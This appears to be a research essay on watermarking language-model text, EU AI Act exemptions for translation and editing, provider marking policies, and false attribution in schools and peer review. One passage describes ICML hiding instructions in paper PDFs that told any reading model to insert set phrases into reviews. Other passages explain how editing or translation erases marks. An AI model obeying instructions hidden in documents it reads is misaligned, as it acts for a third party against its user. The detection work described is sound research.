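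In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA models on tasks with a right answer, using six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and factual questions. Aaronson's watermark left the smallest model's average score practically unchanged at 20.5%, while the green-list watermark reduced it to 19.1%. These were 2023 models, but the difference comes from the watermarks, because only Aaronson's preserves the model's probabilities on average. When Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text in 2026, it affected prose no more than changing the random seed did. On code, one model lost three percentage points of correctness and the other showed no measurable loss.

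The result from the Gemini trial therefore probably carries over to ordinary translation, but the evidence is weaker for contracts or medical instructions, where one wrong term can matter a great deal. The reassuring calculation for "partitions" also doesn't apply to the distorting version of SynthID-Text, which changes the model's probabilities to give a stronger signal. Comparing translations from the same model with and without the watermark would settle the question, but by September 2026 neither Google nor Anthropic had released paired outputs of this kind for any task.

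### Marked passages and second marks

In *WaterSeeker*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how much surrounding human text dilutes a watermark. They had Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B write passages of 100 to 400 tokens with either the green-list watermark or Aaronson's, then inserted each passage into a 10,000-token text from Wikipedia. Tests of the whole text missed at least 98% of the watermarked passages.

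WaterSeeker, the team's own detector, averages the scores in a 50-token window that slides along the text. It picks out stretches with unusually high averages, then tests different start and end points around them. It missed 21% of the Llama passages with the green-list mark and 30% of those with Aaronson's, at false-alarm rates of 1.7% and 1%. An exhaustive search missed only slightly fewer, but took at least 27 minutes per text, while WaterSeeker took less than two seconds.

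This result doesn't justify Savenkov's inference that a detector would flag a human translation after a marked model had lightly edited it. The model wrote every word of the inserted passages, and each passage was continuous, whereas the corrections in a proofread essay are scattered. The detection rates might be lower for current models, whose wording is more predictable, and Pan and colleagues didn't test SynthID-Text. Their general finding should still hold, since dilution affects any detector that adds up scores over a whole text.

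Translation largely erases any mark in the source text, but two marks can end up in the same text when a second marked model edits it without changing the language. For example, Claude might translate the Polish essay and Gemini might then edit the English. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied such combinations in *Lost in Overlap*, using texts of up to 128 tokens and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Their main results are for Llama-2-13B. When the second model reworded a text and added a strong mark, the detector usually found the second mark and missed the first. When both marks were weak, the outcome depended on the watermarking methods, and sometimes neither mark was reliably detectable. When the second model replaced only some of the words, the first mark mostly survived.

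Savenkov's summary, that "the later one wins", is therefore too simple. Gemini's mark may replace Claude's if Gemini thoroughly rewrites Claude's translation, but Claude's mark should remain if Gemini only corrects the punctuation. Luo and colleagues tested older watermarks that alter the model's probabilities, so it is less certain how two SynthID-Text marks with different keys would interact.

### False detections in repetitive text

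Repetitive text can make a detector report a watermark with high confidence when there is none. In a 2023 study, Fernandez and colleagues ran detectors on 100,000 unmarked Wikipedia texts of 256 tokens each, using ten different keys. The detectors flagged far more of them than the standard formulas predicted. One text, about a genus of insects, contained a list that repeated the same line-break pattern, and it got a score that should occur by chance only once in a billion trillion tests.

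The formulas assume that each position is an independent coin toss, but a repeated run of tokens gets the same score every time. Suppose a 200-token list contains the same run 40 times, and the key gives the run's last token a 1. The detector counts this one lucky toss as 40 heads. If the other 160 tokens score 1 half the time, the total is 120 instead of the expected 100, which gives a z-score of 2.8 and a false detection at the 1% threshold.

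The researchers solved most of the problem by counting each distinct run only once. The observed false-alarm rates then matched the predicted ones in nearly every setting. Newer language models don't make this error less likely, because it comes from the detector and occurs on text that contains no mark. The risk is greatest for the kind of text that many transformation tasks produce, such as a translated product catalogue, notes a model has reformatted as bullet points, or an interview transcript with the speaker's name on every line.

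Counting repeats once may not be enough, because some phrases are common throughout a language and a key may happen to favour them. In the 2025 rephrasing study, Fernandez and colleagues therefore tried 50 keys for each setting, kept the one that performed best on unmarked text, and checked the false-alarm rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. Nemecek and colleagues found that no company with a deployed text watermark had published how it calibrates its detector, so outsiders can't tell whether these companies make similar corrections.

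## What EU law exempts and what providers mark

The EU's AI Act does not require a mark on text that a model has only proofread, transcribed or translated. Anthropic still marks Claude's translations because it marks everything its supported models write. OpenAI and Google mark less text, but the known limits depend on the user's region or the product rather than the task.

### The duty to mark and its exceptions

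Article 50(2) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers AI systems that generate or manipulate text, images, audio or video. Providers must mark these systems' output in a machine-readable format and make sure that people can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the aim is to help people tell AI-generated content from other content and so reduce deception, impersonation and fraud.

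A text can fall under this duty even if a person wrote most of it. If a model translated the student's Polish essay and added its own conclusion, the result would count as synthetic content.

The article has three exceptions. One is for systems that the law authorises to detect or prosecute crimes, and it has no bearing on ordinary translation or editing. The other two do:

- **Standard editing.** The duty does not apply to the extent that a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing".
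- **Minor alteration.** The duty does not apply where a system makes no substantial change to "the input data provided by the deployer or the semantics thereof". Semantics here means the meaning of the input.

The Act defines a "deployer" as a person or organisation that uses an AI system, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Read literally, the minor-alteration exception would therefore not cover someone who translates a letter to a relative, but the Commission's examples do not distinguish between personal and professional use.

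The European Commission interprets these phrases in its guidelines dated 20 July 2026. The download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), lists them as adopted. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority.

Article 50(4) separately requires publishers and other organisations that use AI to disclose when AI has generated or manipulated a text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to do so if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that publishes an unreviewed machine translation may therefore still have to tell its readers that AI produced it, even if the translation is exempt from watermarking.

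### How the Commission sorts tasks

The European Commission defines standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution, for example through small edits to grammar, readability or format. This excludes generating new content and making material changes that affect the content's meaning, style or intent. For the minor-alteration exception, the Commission asks whether the system has significantly manipulated the input or its meaning, which it says needs to be assessed case by case. It gives a single list of examples for both exceptions and a list of changes that require marking.

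| Task | Does the output need a mark? | The Commission's reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a conversation | No | The meaning stays the same |
| Formatting or converting a file | No | The meaning and substance stay the same |
| Correcting grammar and spelling | No | The substance, meaning, style and message stay the same |
| Minor stylistic polishing | No | The same condition as for grammar |
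| Translating text | No | No separate condition |
| Helping a disabled person to communicate through assistive technology | No | The system only transforms the person's own input |
| Paraphrasing or rewriting | Yes, beyond minor stylistic correction | The style, structure and meaning change |
| Summarising | Yes | The meaning changes |

Expanding notes into a letter is on neither list, but it adds new content, so it can hardly count as standard editing.

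The exceptions apply to each output separately. If one system can both generate text and make minor alterations, its provider has to mark the generated text but not the altered text. If the Polish student asks a chatbot to translate the essay and then, in the same conversation, to write a 200-word abstract of it, only the abstract has to be marked. A company therefore has to determine which of its chatbot's outputs are exempt, unless it decides to mark everything.

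Some common requests are hard to classify, such as asking a model to make an email more formal while keeping its meaning. Under the Commission's definition, a material change of style is enough to end the exemption, but its example of a paraphrase that needs a mark involves changes of style, structure and meaning together. The definition is more general, so a cautious provider would mark the formal email.

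A close translation of the essay fits the Commission's list of exemptions, but if the student also asks the model to halve its length, the model has to decide what to leave out, as it would in a summary. A model that adapts an advertising slogan for another country may keep very little of the original wording or meaning. The list exempts translations without a separate condition, but the case-by-case assessment would probably exclude such an adaptation.

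A transcript of a meeting is exempt, but minutes that condense an hour's discussion into a page are a summary. The Commission mentions only conversations, so a lecture by one speaker is not strictly on the list. However, the reason it gives for the exemption, that a transcript does not alter the meaning, also applies to a lecture.

Some output is outside Article 50(2), so it needs no exception. The Commission includes in this group source code, with any comments integral to it, and very short outputs such as single words and image captions. It also excludes systems that merely reproduce or arrange existing content, and internal analytical processes that extract and structure data without summarising it. If an archive used such a process to pull the names and dates from a thousand letters into a table, the table would need no mark, but a one-paragraph summary of each letter would.

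The legal test is close to the meaning criterion but also considers style. A watermark's strength depends on the wording, so the texts that legally need a mark are not always the ones that can carry a strong one. A translated essay, for example, is exempt although it can carry a detectable mark. A news summary must be marked, but the mark may be weak if most of the words come from the article. The Commission accepts that providers can do only what is technically feasible for each type of content, so a weak mark would not necessarily break the law.

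### How translation became exempt

In May 2026, the European Commission took the opposite position on translation. Its *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) came out on 8 May and was open for consultation until 3 June. According to Covington, the draft counted AI translation as a substantive change that needed a mark. An analysis of the draft on Conventus Law, a legal news site, gave translation as an example of the single-purpose tools that Article 50(2) would cover. Under that reading, a company offering only machine translation would have needed both a marking method and a detector.

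The July text still covers systems with a narrow purpose, but its section on marking mentions translation only once, in the list of exempt tasks. The Commission says the guidelines draw on comments on the draft and input from member states, but the passage on exceptions gives no reason for the change.

The exemption may reflect the Act's aims, since marking a faithful translation would do little against fraud or impersonation. A reader of a translated instruction manual, for example, mainly wants to know whether the manufacturer stands behind the instructions, and a faithful translation doesn't deceive anyone about that. The Act also refers to the semantics of the input, which suggests that its drafters cared about whether a system changes what a text means.

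The wording of the two exceptions supports the change less clearly. A translation replaces every word but keeps the meaning, so whether it qualifies as a minor alteration depends on how one reads "the input data [...] or the semantics thereof". Translation qualifies if preserving the meaning is enough, but not if a system must leave both the input data and the meaning substantially unaltered. The Commission calls an alteration substantial when a system has significantly manipulated the input data "or its semantics", which seems to favour the stricter reading.

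Translation does not clearly count as standard editing either. Few people would call it a small edit, though it could be described as preparing an existing text for distribution to new readers. The Commission lists translation in the same entry as grammar correction and does not say which of the two exceptions covers it.

The exemption for translation therefore rests more on the Commission's list than on the text of the Act. If a dispute reached the Court of Justice, the judges could decide that the Commission's first view was correct. A provider thus takes a legal risk by leaving translations unmarked, but almost none by leaving corrected punctuation unmarked. The risk for translations is probably small while regulators follow the guidelines, but a company planning its marking system for several years has some reason to consider it.

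### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content is voluntary and sets out how providers can meet the duty. After the Commission published the Code, OpenAI announced its support on 11 June in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026). Nemecek and colleagues report that about 190 organisations had signed it by 2 August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. A provider can cite a code as evidence of compliance if the EU has assessed that code as adequate. A provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duty and must show compliance another way.

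Under the Code, watermarking is one acceptable technique, and most of the public argument has been about it. The final guidelines let a provider use one technique or a combination, as long as the result is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable.

The Code applies a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, to free-form text. Information Age describes the rule as an exception for "very short text". Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that, in OpenAI's tests of its own watermark, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. OpenAI said the detection rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics.

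The Code's length limit suits open-ended prose better than translation, because a translation must be several times as long to reach the same detection score. If a provider chose to mark translations, many of those just above the limit would probably be too short to test reliably.

The duties begin in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | New systems must mark their output from launch |
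| 2 December 2026 | Systems already on the market before August must do so too |
| 2 February 2027 | Signatories' detection must be interoperable |

Each company has its own watermark key and may use a different method, so a teacher who wants to know whether any major model helped with an essay now has to check with each provider separately. The European Commission allows companies to use their own detectors for now, but wants them to move to a shared tool that doesn't depend on the provider and that people can ideally run on their own devices.

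The Code could lead to a common way of reading marks while providers still follow different rules about which tasks to mark. A shared detector would make those differences more confusing. Suppose one company marks translations and another uses the exemption. If two students translate equally original essays, each with a different company's model, the detector will flag only one of the essays.

The Commission says the means of detection must be available to people who may encounter the content, but for now few people can run a text detector. Anthropic offers its detector as a private preview to organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational bodies, and to some business customers that have to check their own output. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations one by one. A school could ask Anthropic for access, but a student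 could not check her translated essay herself before handing it in.

### Marking exempt text is allowed

An exemption in Article 50(2) removes a provider's duty to mark text, but the provider may still watermark a translation, a corrected essay or a transcript. A student who would prefer an unmarked translation can't use the exemption to demand one.

The Commission also lets providers add the mark after the text is finished, build it into the software that runs the model, or apply it in the model itself. If the mark is applied in the model, exempting particular tasks would be very difficult, because the same sampling process produces every kind of text. By permitting this option, the Commission in effect accepts that some exempt text will carry a mark.

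This weakens the legal side of Padolsey's complaint that universal marking discards distinctions the law was meant to preserve. Those distinctions still limit what the state can require of a provider, even when the provider marks more than the law requires. His complaint is stronger as a criticism of the policy, since legislators and the Commission evidently saw less need to mark a translation than a newly generated article.

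The guidelines nowhere suggest that marking an exempt machine translation would be a breach, and the translation is still output of the provider's system. One could object that marking everything makes detection less reliable, since the Commission defines reliability as the ability to accurately distinguish AI-generated or manipulated content from other content. If an exempt translation counts as "other content", a detector that flags it has made an error under this definition, even though it has read the watermark correctly. But a court would probably need a clearer rule than this definition before it told a company to remove a mark.

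The AI Act's penalties encourage providers to mark more text than the law requires. A provider that breaks its transparency duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act sets no fine for marking exempt text. A provider that used a classifier to leave translations unmarked would risk a fine whenever the classifier mistook a summary for a translation, and would gain no legal benefit when the classifier was right. It would therefore need some other reason to use the exemption, such as customers who want unmarked text or a wish to avoid false attribution.

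### Anthropic marks every task, everywhere

Anthropic's model-level marking covers its chat app, its coding tool Claude Code, its API (which other companies' software uses to access Claude) and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The mark is on by default and, as Nemecek and colleagues note, users can't turn it off. So a company that builds a translation service on a supported Claude model will deliver marked translations, even if Article 50(2) covers nothing the service does.

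The company justifies marking translations by the wording criterion, but it doesn't discuss the Commission's exemption or say why it chose not to use it. It does warn that Claude's output can carry a mark even if the ideas, text or data came from someone else, giving proofreading, translation and file conversion as examples.

Anthropic says it marks text outside Europe because it doesn't yet have "a durable way to scope it by region", and that it will keep evaluating other approaches. It doesn't explain what would make a method durable, but text crosses borders easily. For example, someone in Canada can translate an essay and email it to a teacher in Kraków.

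When Anthropic added the mark to models it had released before August, it warned that text from six of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry it at non-default settings of temperature, top_p or top_k. The last two restrict the model to its most likely words. Translation software often uses a low temperature, so some translations from these older models may carry no detectable mark. This technical limitation applies equally to a poem or a news article written with the same settings.

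### OpenAI marks by region

OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it. Nemecek and colleagues list two of its concerns. At OpenAI's scale, even a low false positive rate would wrongly flag many texts. The burden would also fall more heavily on some users, particularly non-native speakers who rely more on AI for help with writing. An exemption for translation and proofreading would have addressed part of the second concern.

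OpenAI changed its policy on 5 October 2026. Over the following weeks, ChatGPT and the company's coding agent Codex were to start marking text for users in the EU on all free and paid plans, using a method called textGrain. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI presented the change as a response to the AI Act and called text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo quotes the company as saying that it is "not making text watermarking a global default at launch".

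OpenAI has not published a rule on which tasks it watermarks. It refers to "eligible" text and users, but Rijo found that its documents do not give the criteria for ChatGPT or Codex output. Eligibility could depend on a minimum length, a list of models or an exemption for translations. Most people can't check, because OpenAI keeps its detector off the public web. An approved researcher could test whether translations are marked by asking ChatGPT for a few hundred long ones from an EU account and counting how many carry the watermark.

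The regional limit shows that a company can treat users differently by location, at least where they have accounts, but it may not match the reach of the law. According to the European Commission, the Act also applies to a provider outside the EU if people use its system's output in the EU. The Commission makes an allowance for incidental or unforeseeable use, but only for systems that are not on the EU market, and ChatGPT is. OpenAI's approach leaves it unclear who, if anyone, should have marked a summary that a user in New York generates for a colleague in Paris. A translation would not raise this question, because it would be exempt in either city.

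Editing also matters more for translation than for many other uses, because professional translators often revise a machine translation before they deliver it. In OpenAI's tests, detection dropped to 17% when 25% of the words changed, and a thorough revision could easily change that many. Even if ChatGPT marks translations in the EU, the watermark may not be detected in the version a client receives from a careful translator.

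OpenAI makes the watermark optional for developers who use its API. It is off by default, but customers in any country can turn it on for certain models. OpenAI is also working with its cloud partners to offer the same option, according to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

### Google marks by product

Google began marking text in Gemini's consumer products in 2024, two years before the EU duty applied. According to a reply on Google's developer forum, text from the Gemini API is not marked. A forum reply is weaker evidence than a policy page, and Google may have changed its practice as the December deadline approached.

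An essay translated in the Gemini app would carry the watermark unless Google switched it off for that request. Nemecek and colleagues mention no such switch in their account of the deployment.

The Act's definition of a provider helps explain the API policies of Google and OpenAI. The Act places the duty on whoever offers an AI system under its own name, which can be a small company whose app runs on a large company's model. The small company may rely on the model developer's mark but remains responsible for complying. OpenAI says the option lets customers "decide how watermarking fits their transparency obligations". Anthropic also tells companies building products on Claude to assess for themselves what Article 50 requires of them.

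A translation company can therefore use the exemption by leaving the mark off if it builds its service on OpenAI's API. Google's API has no mark to switch off, if the forum reply is still correct. The company can't turn the mark off on a supported Claude model. A company that sells summaries in the EU needs a mark, which a supported Claude model adds automatically. It has to switch the mark on if it uses OpenAI's API, and may have to find its own marking method if it uses Gemini.

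The translation company can leave all its output unmarked only while its product stays narrow. If it adds a button that summarises the translated document, the summaries need marks, and the company will have to use different settings for translations and summaries. That is still much easier than sorting the requests people type into a general chatbot, because the button shows which kind of request the user made.

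### China and California

China's labelling rules for AI-generated content have applied since September 2025 and have no general exception for standard editing. Providers must put a label in the metadata of generated files, and the rules encourage them to add digital watermarks to the content itself. Some services, including those that write or edit text in the way a person would, must also add a visible label. A user can ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must then make the user's responsibilities clear and keep a record for at least six months. Because this option covers generated essays as well as edited ones, it resembles a user setting more than a task exemption.

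California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to build hidden disclosures into images, video and audio that their systems create or alter. It does not cover text, so translation and proofreading need no exemption.

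## What a detected mark proves and the cost of false attribution

Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark "cannot distinguish 'Claude wrote this' from 'Claude heavily edited this.'" How often a positive result leads to false attribution therefore depends on the mix of texts people test.

### One thousand essays

Suppose a university tests 1,000 essays for one provider's watermark. The provider's model generated 200 of them from the assignment question. Students wrote another 200 themselves, then had the model translate or heavily edit them. Students wrote the other 600 without using the model. These numbers and the detection rates in the table are invented.

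| Essays | Number | Share flagged | Flags if the provider marks everything | Flags if it leaves transformed text unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 200 | 95% | 190 | 190 |
| Translated or heavily edited | 200 | 60% | 120 | 2 |
| Untouched | 600 | 1% | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 316 | 198 |

If the provider marks everything, 190 of the 316 flagged essays (60%) are generated and 120 (38%) are transformed. A teacher who took every flag as proof that the model wrote the essay would wrongly accuse 126 students, six because of statistical false positives and 120 because of false attribution.

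If the provider improved its detector so that it flagged only 0.1% of untouched essays, the six statistical false positives would drop to about one, but the 120 false attributions would remain. Making the detector more sensitive would increase them. If it flagged every generated essay and 90% of the transformed ones, it would flag 180 students who had written their own essays, and the share of flagged essays that were generated would fall to about 52%.

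The detector flags generated essays at 95 times the rate of untouched ones, but at only about 1.6 times the rate of transformed ones. A flag is therefore strong evidence that the model was involved, but weak evidence that it generated the essay rather than transformed it. If the provider left transformed text unmarked, the detector would flag it at the same 1% rate as other unmarked text, and 190 of the 198 flagged essays (96%) would be generated.

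That figure assumes that the provider recognises every transformation and that no student disguises a generated essay as a translation. The 60% detection rate is also an average across tasks. The rate would be close to 1% for light proofreading and could be much higher for long translations.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many essays the model generated and how many it only modified. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja et al., 2026) cites usage data showing that nearly two-thirds of writing-related exchanges with ChatGPT modify text the user supplied. If the 400 essays that involved the model were split in that proportion between modified and generated text, only about 43% of the flagged essays would be generated. Students may use models differently from other people, but the calculation shows how easily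 false attributions could outnumber correct ones.

### Writers working in a second language

The 120 students would not be a random sample of the class. *Catching the wrong students*, by Aformeziem, a doctoral researcher at the University of Strathclyde, cites research finding that international students in the UK use AI mainly to overcome language barriers, learn academic conventions and meet their courses' writing standards. International students make up 24% of UK higher education students and 51% of postgraduates.

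The best-known evidence about second-language writers comes from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which tested seven detectors that judge text by its style. They misclassified over 61% of essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated, and almost none by native writers. Aformeziem explains that people writing in a second language tend to use shorter sentences and less varied vocabulary, which these detectors count as signs of AI writing. Watermark detectors ignore style, so these false positives don't carry over to them.

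Some style detectors have since become much better at recognising untouched human writing. In *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, Pratama (2025) tested 72 abstracts of journal articles published by 2021, half of them by authors in English-speaking countries. One detector, GPTZero, flagged none of the originals. Pratama then had ChatGPT and Gemini improve the abstracts' readability. GPTZero rated 25% of the improved abstracts by authors in non-English-speaking countries as entirely AI-generated, compared with 11% of those by authors in English-speaking countries.

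This evidence is modest because the sample was small, the study inferred authors' first language from where they worked, and two other detectors showed no significant difference. The gap might exist because a model changes more words when a draft is less fluent. If so, a watermark detector would also flag second-language writers more often, even if it had no bias about style, because the model would have chosen more of their words.

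A larger experiment produced rates close to those in the invented example. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite abstracts from 2013–2015 and write new ones from the full articles. The detector Pangram flagged none of the originals, 64% of the rewritten abstracts and 97% of the new ones. Pangram detects style rather than a watermark, but both signals come from the model's wording. The rewriting prompt asked for text that would "sound better and more human-like", so the 64% rate applies to heavy editing, not to correcting grammar. The researchers did not test translation.

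For light proofreading, a watermark should be fairer than many style detectors, because it would be nearly absent after minimal changes and stronger after major ones. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, tested twelve detectors on human texts that language models had polished to different degrees. When GPT-4o made only minimal changes, the detectors flagged between 10% and 75% of the texts. One detector flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing, so its result barely depended on how much the model had changed.

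Detectors that can label a text "Mixed", as well as "AI" or "Human", lead to fewer outright accusations. Saha, Juneja and colleagues had models polish the grammar, flow and clarity of scientific peer reviews written in 2017 or earlier. Two such detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, labelled 3.1% and 3.4% of the polished reviews "AI", and the rates were similar for reviews that a model had translated. If all 75,000 reviews at a conference the size of NeurIPS 2025 had been polished in this way, a 3% rate would mean 2,250 false accusations.

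In the same study, models sometimes added new points to a review they were polishing when the reviewer attached the paper, set a generous word limit or didn't ask the model to preserve the content. Pangram labelled around 20% of the reviews polished in these looser ways "AI". A student who says that Claude only polished her essay may therefore be sincere but wrong, and comparing the essay with her draft would settle the matter better than a detector could.

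### Cases so far

There appears to be no publicly documented case in which a school, publisher or employer punished someone because of a provider's text watermark. Claude's watermark dates only from August 2026, and few institutions have access to the detector.

In the closest case, a conference planted the watermark itself. In March 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected 497 papers because reviewers linked to them had used language models after agreeing not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper, telling any model that read the file to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases from a list of 170,000, and a person checked every match. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

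This nearly eliminated statistical false positives. The rule prevented false attribution because these reviewers had agreed to use no language model at all, so the organisers needed to show only that a model had been involved. The hidden instruction also worked only if the model read the paper, so a reviewer's own draft would have stayed unmarked if a model had polished it without seeing the paper. Claude's watermark does not indicate what the user supplied.

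Cases based on style detectors show how a wrong accusation can harm the accused. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for higher education in England and Wales, describes one in *AI and academic misconduct* (2025). The detection software Turnitin flagged an international student's coursework, and the university called the student to a viva, an oral examination. The student had used the writing tool Grammarly and believed this was allowed because English was not their first language. They also said the long gap between submission and viva had affected their memory of the work. The university gave them a zero and made them resubmit, but the OIA found their complaint justified.

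Aformeziem describes another case, in which a student told a misconduct panel that they had used Google to find synonyms. The panel recorded this as an admission of paraphrasing with AI, and the OIA partly upheld the student's complaint. A watermark test would probably have helped this student, because synonyms picked from a search do not follow a provider's key. It might not have helped the student who used Grammarly, depending on whether the tool ran on a marked model and how much it rewrote.

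Professional writers face the same problem. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports that editors are using imperfect detectors to screen submissions, and that some writers fear for their reputations and jobs. Requarth, in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, describes a study in which researchers used Pangram and named three *Wall Street Journal* opinion pieces as AI-generated. One of the writers said he used ChatGPT to check grammar but did not paste in its output. When a journalist ran that article through Pangram again, it was rated 100% human.

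Someone accused on the basis of a watermark could not run such a check because, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff points out in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, nobody outside the company can confirm a result. Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) argue in *Heads we win, tails you lose* that AI detection has no place in education, partly because its results are unverifiable and using them violates procedural fairness. The objection to unverifiable results applies less to the provider, which can verify its own watermark, than to the student, who has to take the provider's word for it.

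A watermark could also matter in copyright disputes. The US Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose AI-generated content and describe what the human author contributed. The law firm ArentFox Schiff expects that a watermark could become part of the evidence about authorship, but says "We do not know" whether it would fairly represent a novelist who wrote every word and then had AI edit the book. The firm advises writers to keep records of where and how they used AI.

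False attribution also causes problems for teachers. A student who generated a whole essay can claim to have written it in Polish and had it translated, and the flag cannot disprove this. The more often students give this explanation truthfully, the harder it is for teachers to reject it from a student who is lying.

### What institutions allow

Whether a correct detection harms an honest writer depends largely on the institution's rules. Some ban any use of language models, while others allow polishing or require only disclosure. In 2026, ICML had both a ban and a looser rule, and assigned each reviewer to one of them. EMNLP, a conference on language technology, told reviewers in 2025 that "it is acceptable to use LLMs for paraphrasing, grammatical checks and proof-reading". In 2026, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) required authors and reviewers to disclose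 any use of language models, and said it would reject papers that used them extensively without disclosure.

| Rule | What it allows | What a detected watermark would show |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026, Policy A, for reviewers | No use of language models | A breach, whatever the task |
| ICML 2026, Policy B, for reviewers | Help with understanding the paper and polishing the review | No breach by itself |
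| EMNLP 2025, for reviewers | Paraphrasing, grammar checks and proofreading, but not content | No breach by itself |
| ICLR 2026, for authors | Use that the authors disclose and take responsibility for | A possible breach if they disclosed nothing |

If the university in the example banned all use of AI, 310 of its 316 flags (98%) would be correct. Exempting transformed text would make that ban harder to enforce, because the detector would flag only two of the 200 transformed essays instead of 120. If the university allowed translation and editing, 126 of the 316 flags would be misleading, and an exemption would reduce that number to eight. A task exemption therefore helps institutions that care about who supplied the content, but hinders those that want to ban AI entirely.

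False attribution can do serious harm even under a permissive rule. ICML's *LLM Policy* treats any departure from a reviewer's assigned rule as a violation of academic integrity, for which the organisers may reject the reviewer's own papers. A reviewer who used AI only to polish a review could lose months of work if the organisers misread the watermark as proof that AI wrote it.

The rules often don't address translation. EMNLP's sentence covers paraphrasing and proofreading but does not mention translation, so a reviewer who drafts in Korean has to guess whether they may use a model to translate the review into English. Paraphrasing usually changes the meaning more than translation does, which suggests that translation should be allowed, but a cautious reviewer might not want to rely on that argument.

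According to Pratama, journals broadly accept the use of language models to improve readability, though many ask authors to disclose it. Some authors do not disclose it because they consider it unnecessary or fear that readers will doubt their work. Pratama suggests that editors instead assume some AI copy-editing unless the authors declare "no AI involvement". Under that rule, an editor would have little reason to be alarmed by a watermark in a translated paper.

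Some universities have stopped using Turnitin's AI detection, including Waterloo in Canada in September 2025 and Curtin in Australia in January 2026. Aformeziem says that Waterloo cited unreliability and the risk of wrongful accusation. A watermark detector might resolve the concern about reliability, but not fully the one about wrongful accusation.

### Would careful wording prevent the error?

A defender of universal marking could reply that false attribution is the reader's mistake, and that providers can prevent it by describing results accurately. Anthropic already says that a detected mark means the content "may have been generated or processed by Claude". A provider could also state beside every positive result that translating the writer's own work would produce the same result. Adding this note would be easy, and some teachers would heed it.

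Experience with style detectors suggests that many people would read too much into a detected mark. Turnitin's chief product officer has said that the company's scores should not be the only basis for misconduct proceedings, but Aformeziem writes that in UK universities they frequently are. NPR (2025) reports that a teacher in Maryland accused a 17-year-old, Ailsa Ostovitz, of using AI and sent her a screenshot showing a 30.76% probability that she had, which at face value means she probably had not.

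Readers can also misunderstand a detector's score even when the company has explained it. Pangram's percentage estimates how much of a text is AI-written, and the site reports its confidence separately. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer observes that many people still take "100% AI" to mean that the detector is 100% certain. In *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection*, Pangram tells students who have used a lot of AI to clean up a paper that "the paper you wrote is your own, but it is being flagged". A teacher who sees only the percentage would not learn that the company acknowledges this kind of false attribution.

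In some procedures, nobody interprets the detector's result. Xinhua's *As Chinese universities use AI detectors to screen theses* (2026) reports that some universities bar students from defending a thesis if its "AI rate" exceeds a limit, even when it passes the plagiarism check. One student's thesis still scored 30% after five rounds of revision. If a university applied such a rule to watermark scores, a caveat attached to the score would not change the outcome.

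Anthropic may not control the wording that teachers see. It offers detection through an API, so another company could build the detector into its own grading software and reduce the result to a red or green label.

Accurate wording does help people who appeal. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* reports that the OIA has urged universities to consider the limitations of detection tools and their possible bias against disabled students and those whose first language is not English. A student accused because of Claude's watermark could quote Anthropic's statement that the mark does not establish authorship, but by the time she appeals she has already had to defend herself.

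Even a teacher who accepts the caveat still has to find out which of the 316 students wrote their own essays. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the writer's explanation of the work. If that took 20 minutes per student, the university would need about 105 hours, and 126 of the students would not have broken a rule that allows translation and editing. If transformed text were left unmarked, the university would need 66 hours, and eight of the students checked would not have broken the rule.

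The position paper track of NeurIPS 2026 used detector results more carefully. It rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, largely because Pangram had flagged a high share of their passages, but the organisers also considered authors' declarations about AI use and patterns in the submissions. Saha, Juneja and colleagues think polishing alone is unlikely to get most of a paper's passages flagged, if errors in different passages are independent. Looking for a high share of flagged passages would not protect a translated paper from a watermark test, because the model would have worded every passage.

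Careful wording therefore helps, but it probably prevents only a minority of false attributions. It works best where a person has the time to investigate a flag and the authority to disregard it.

### The provider's name on a user's words

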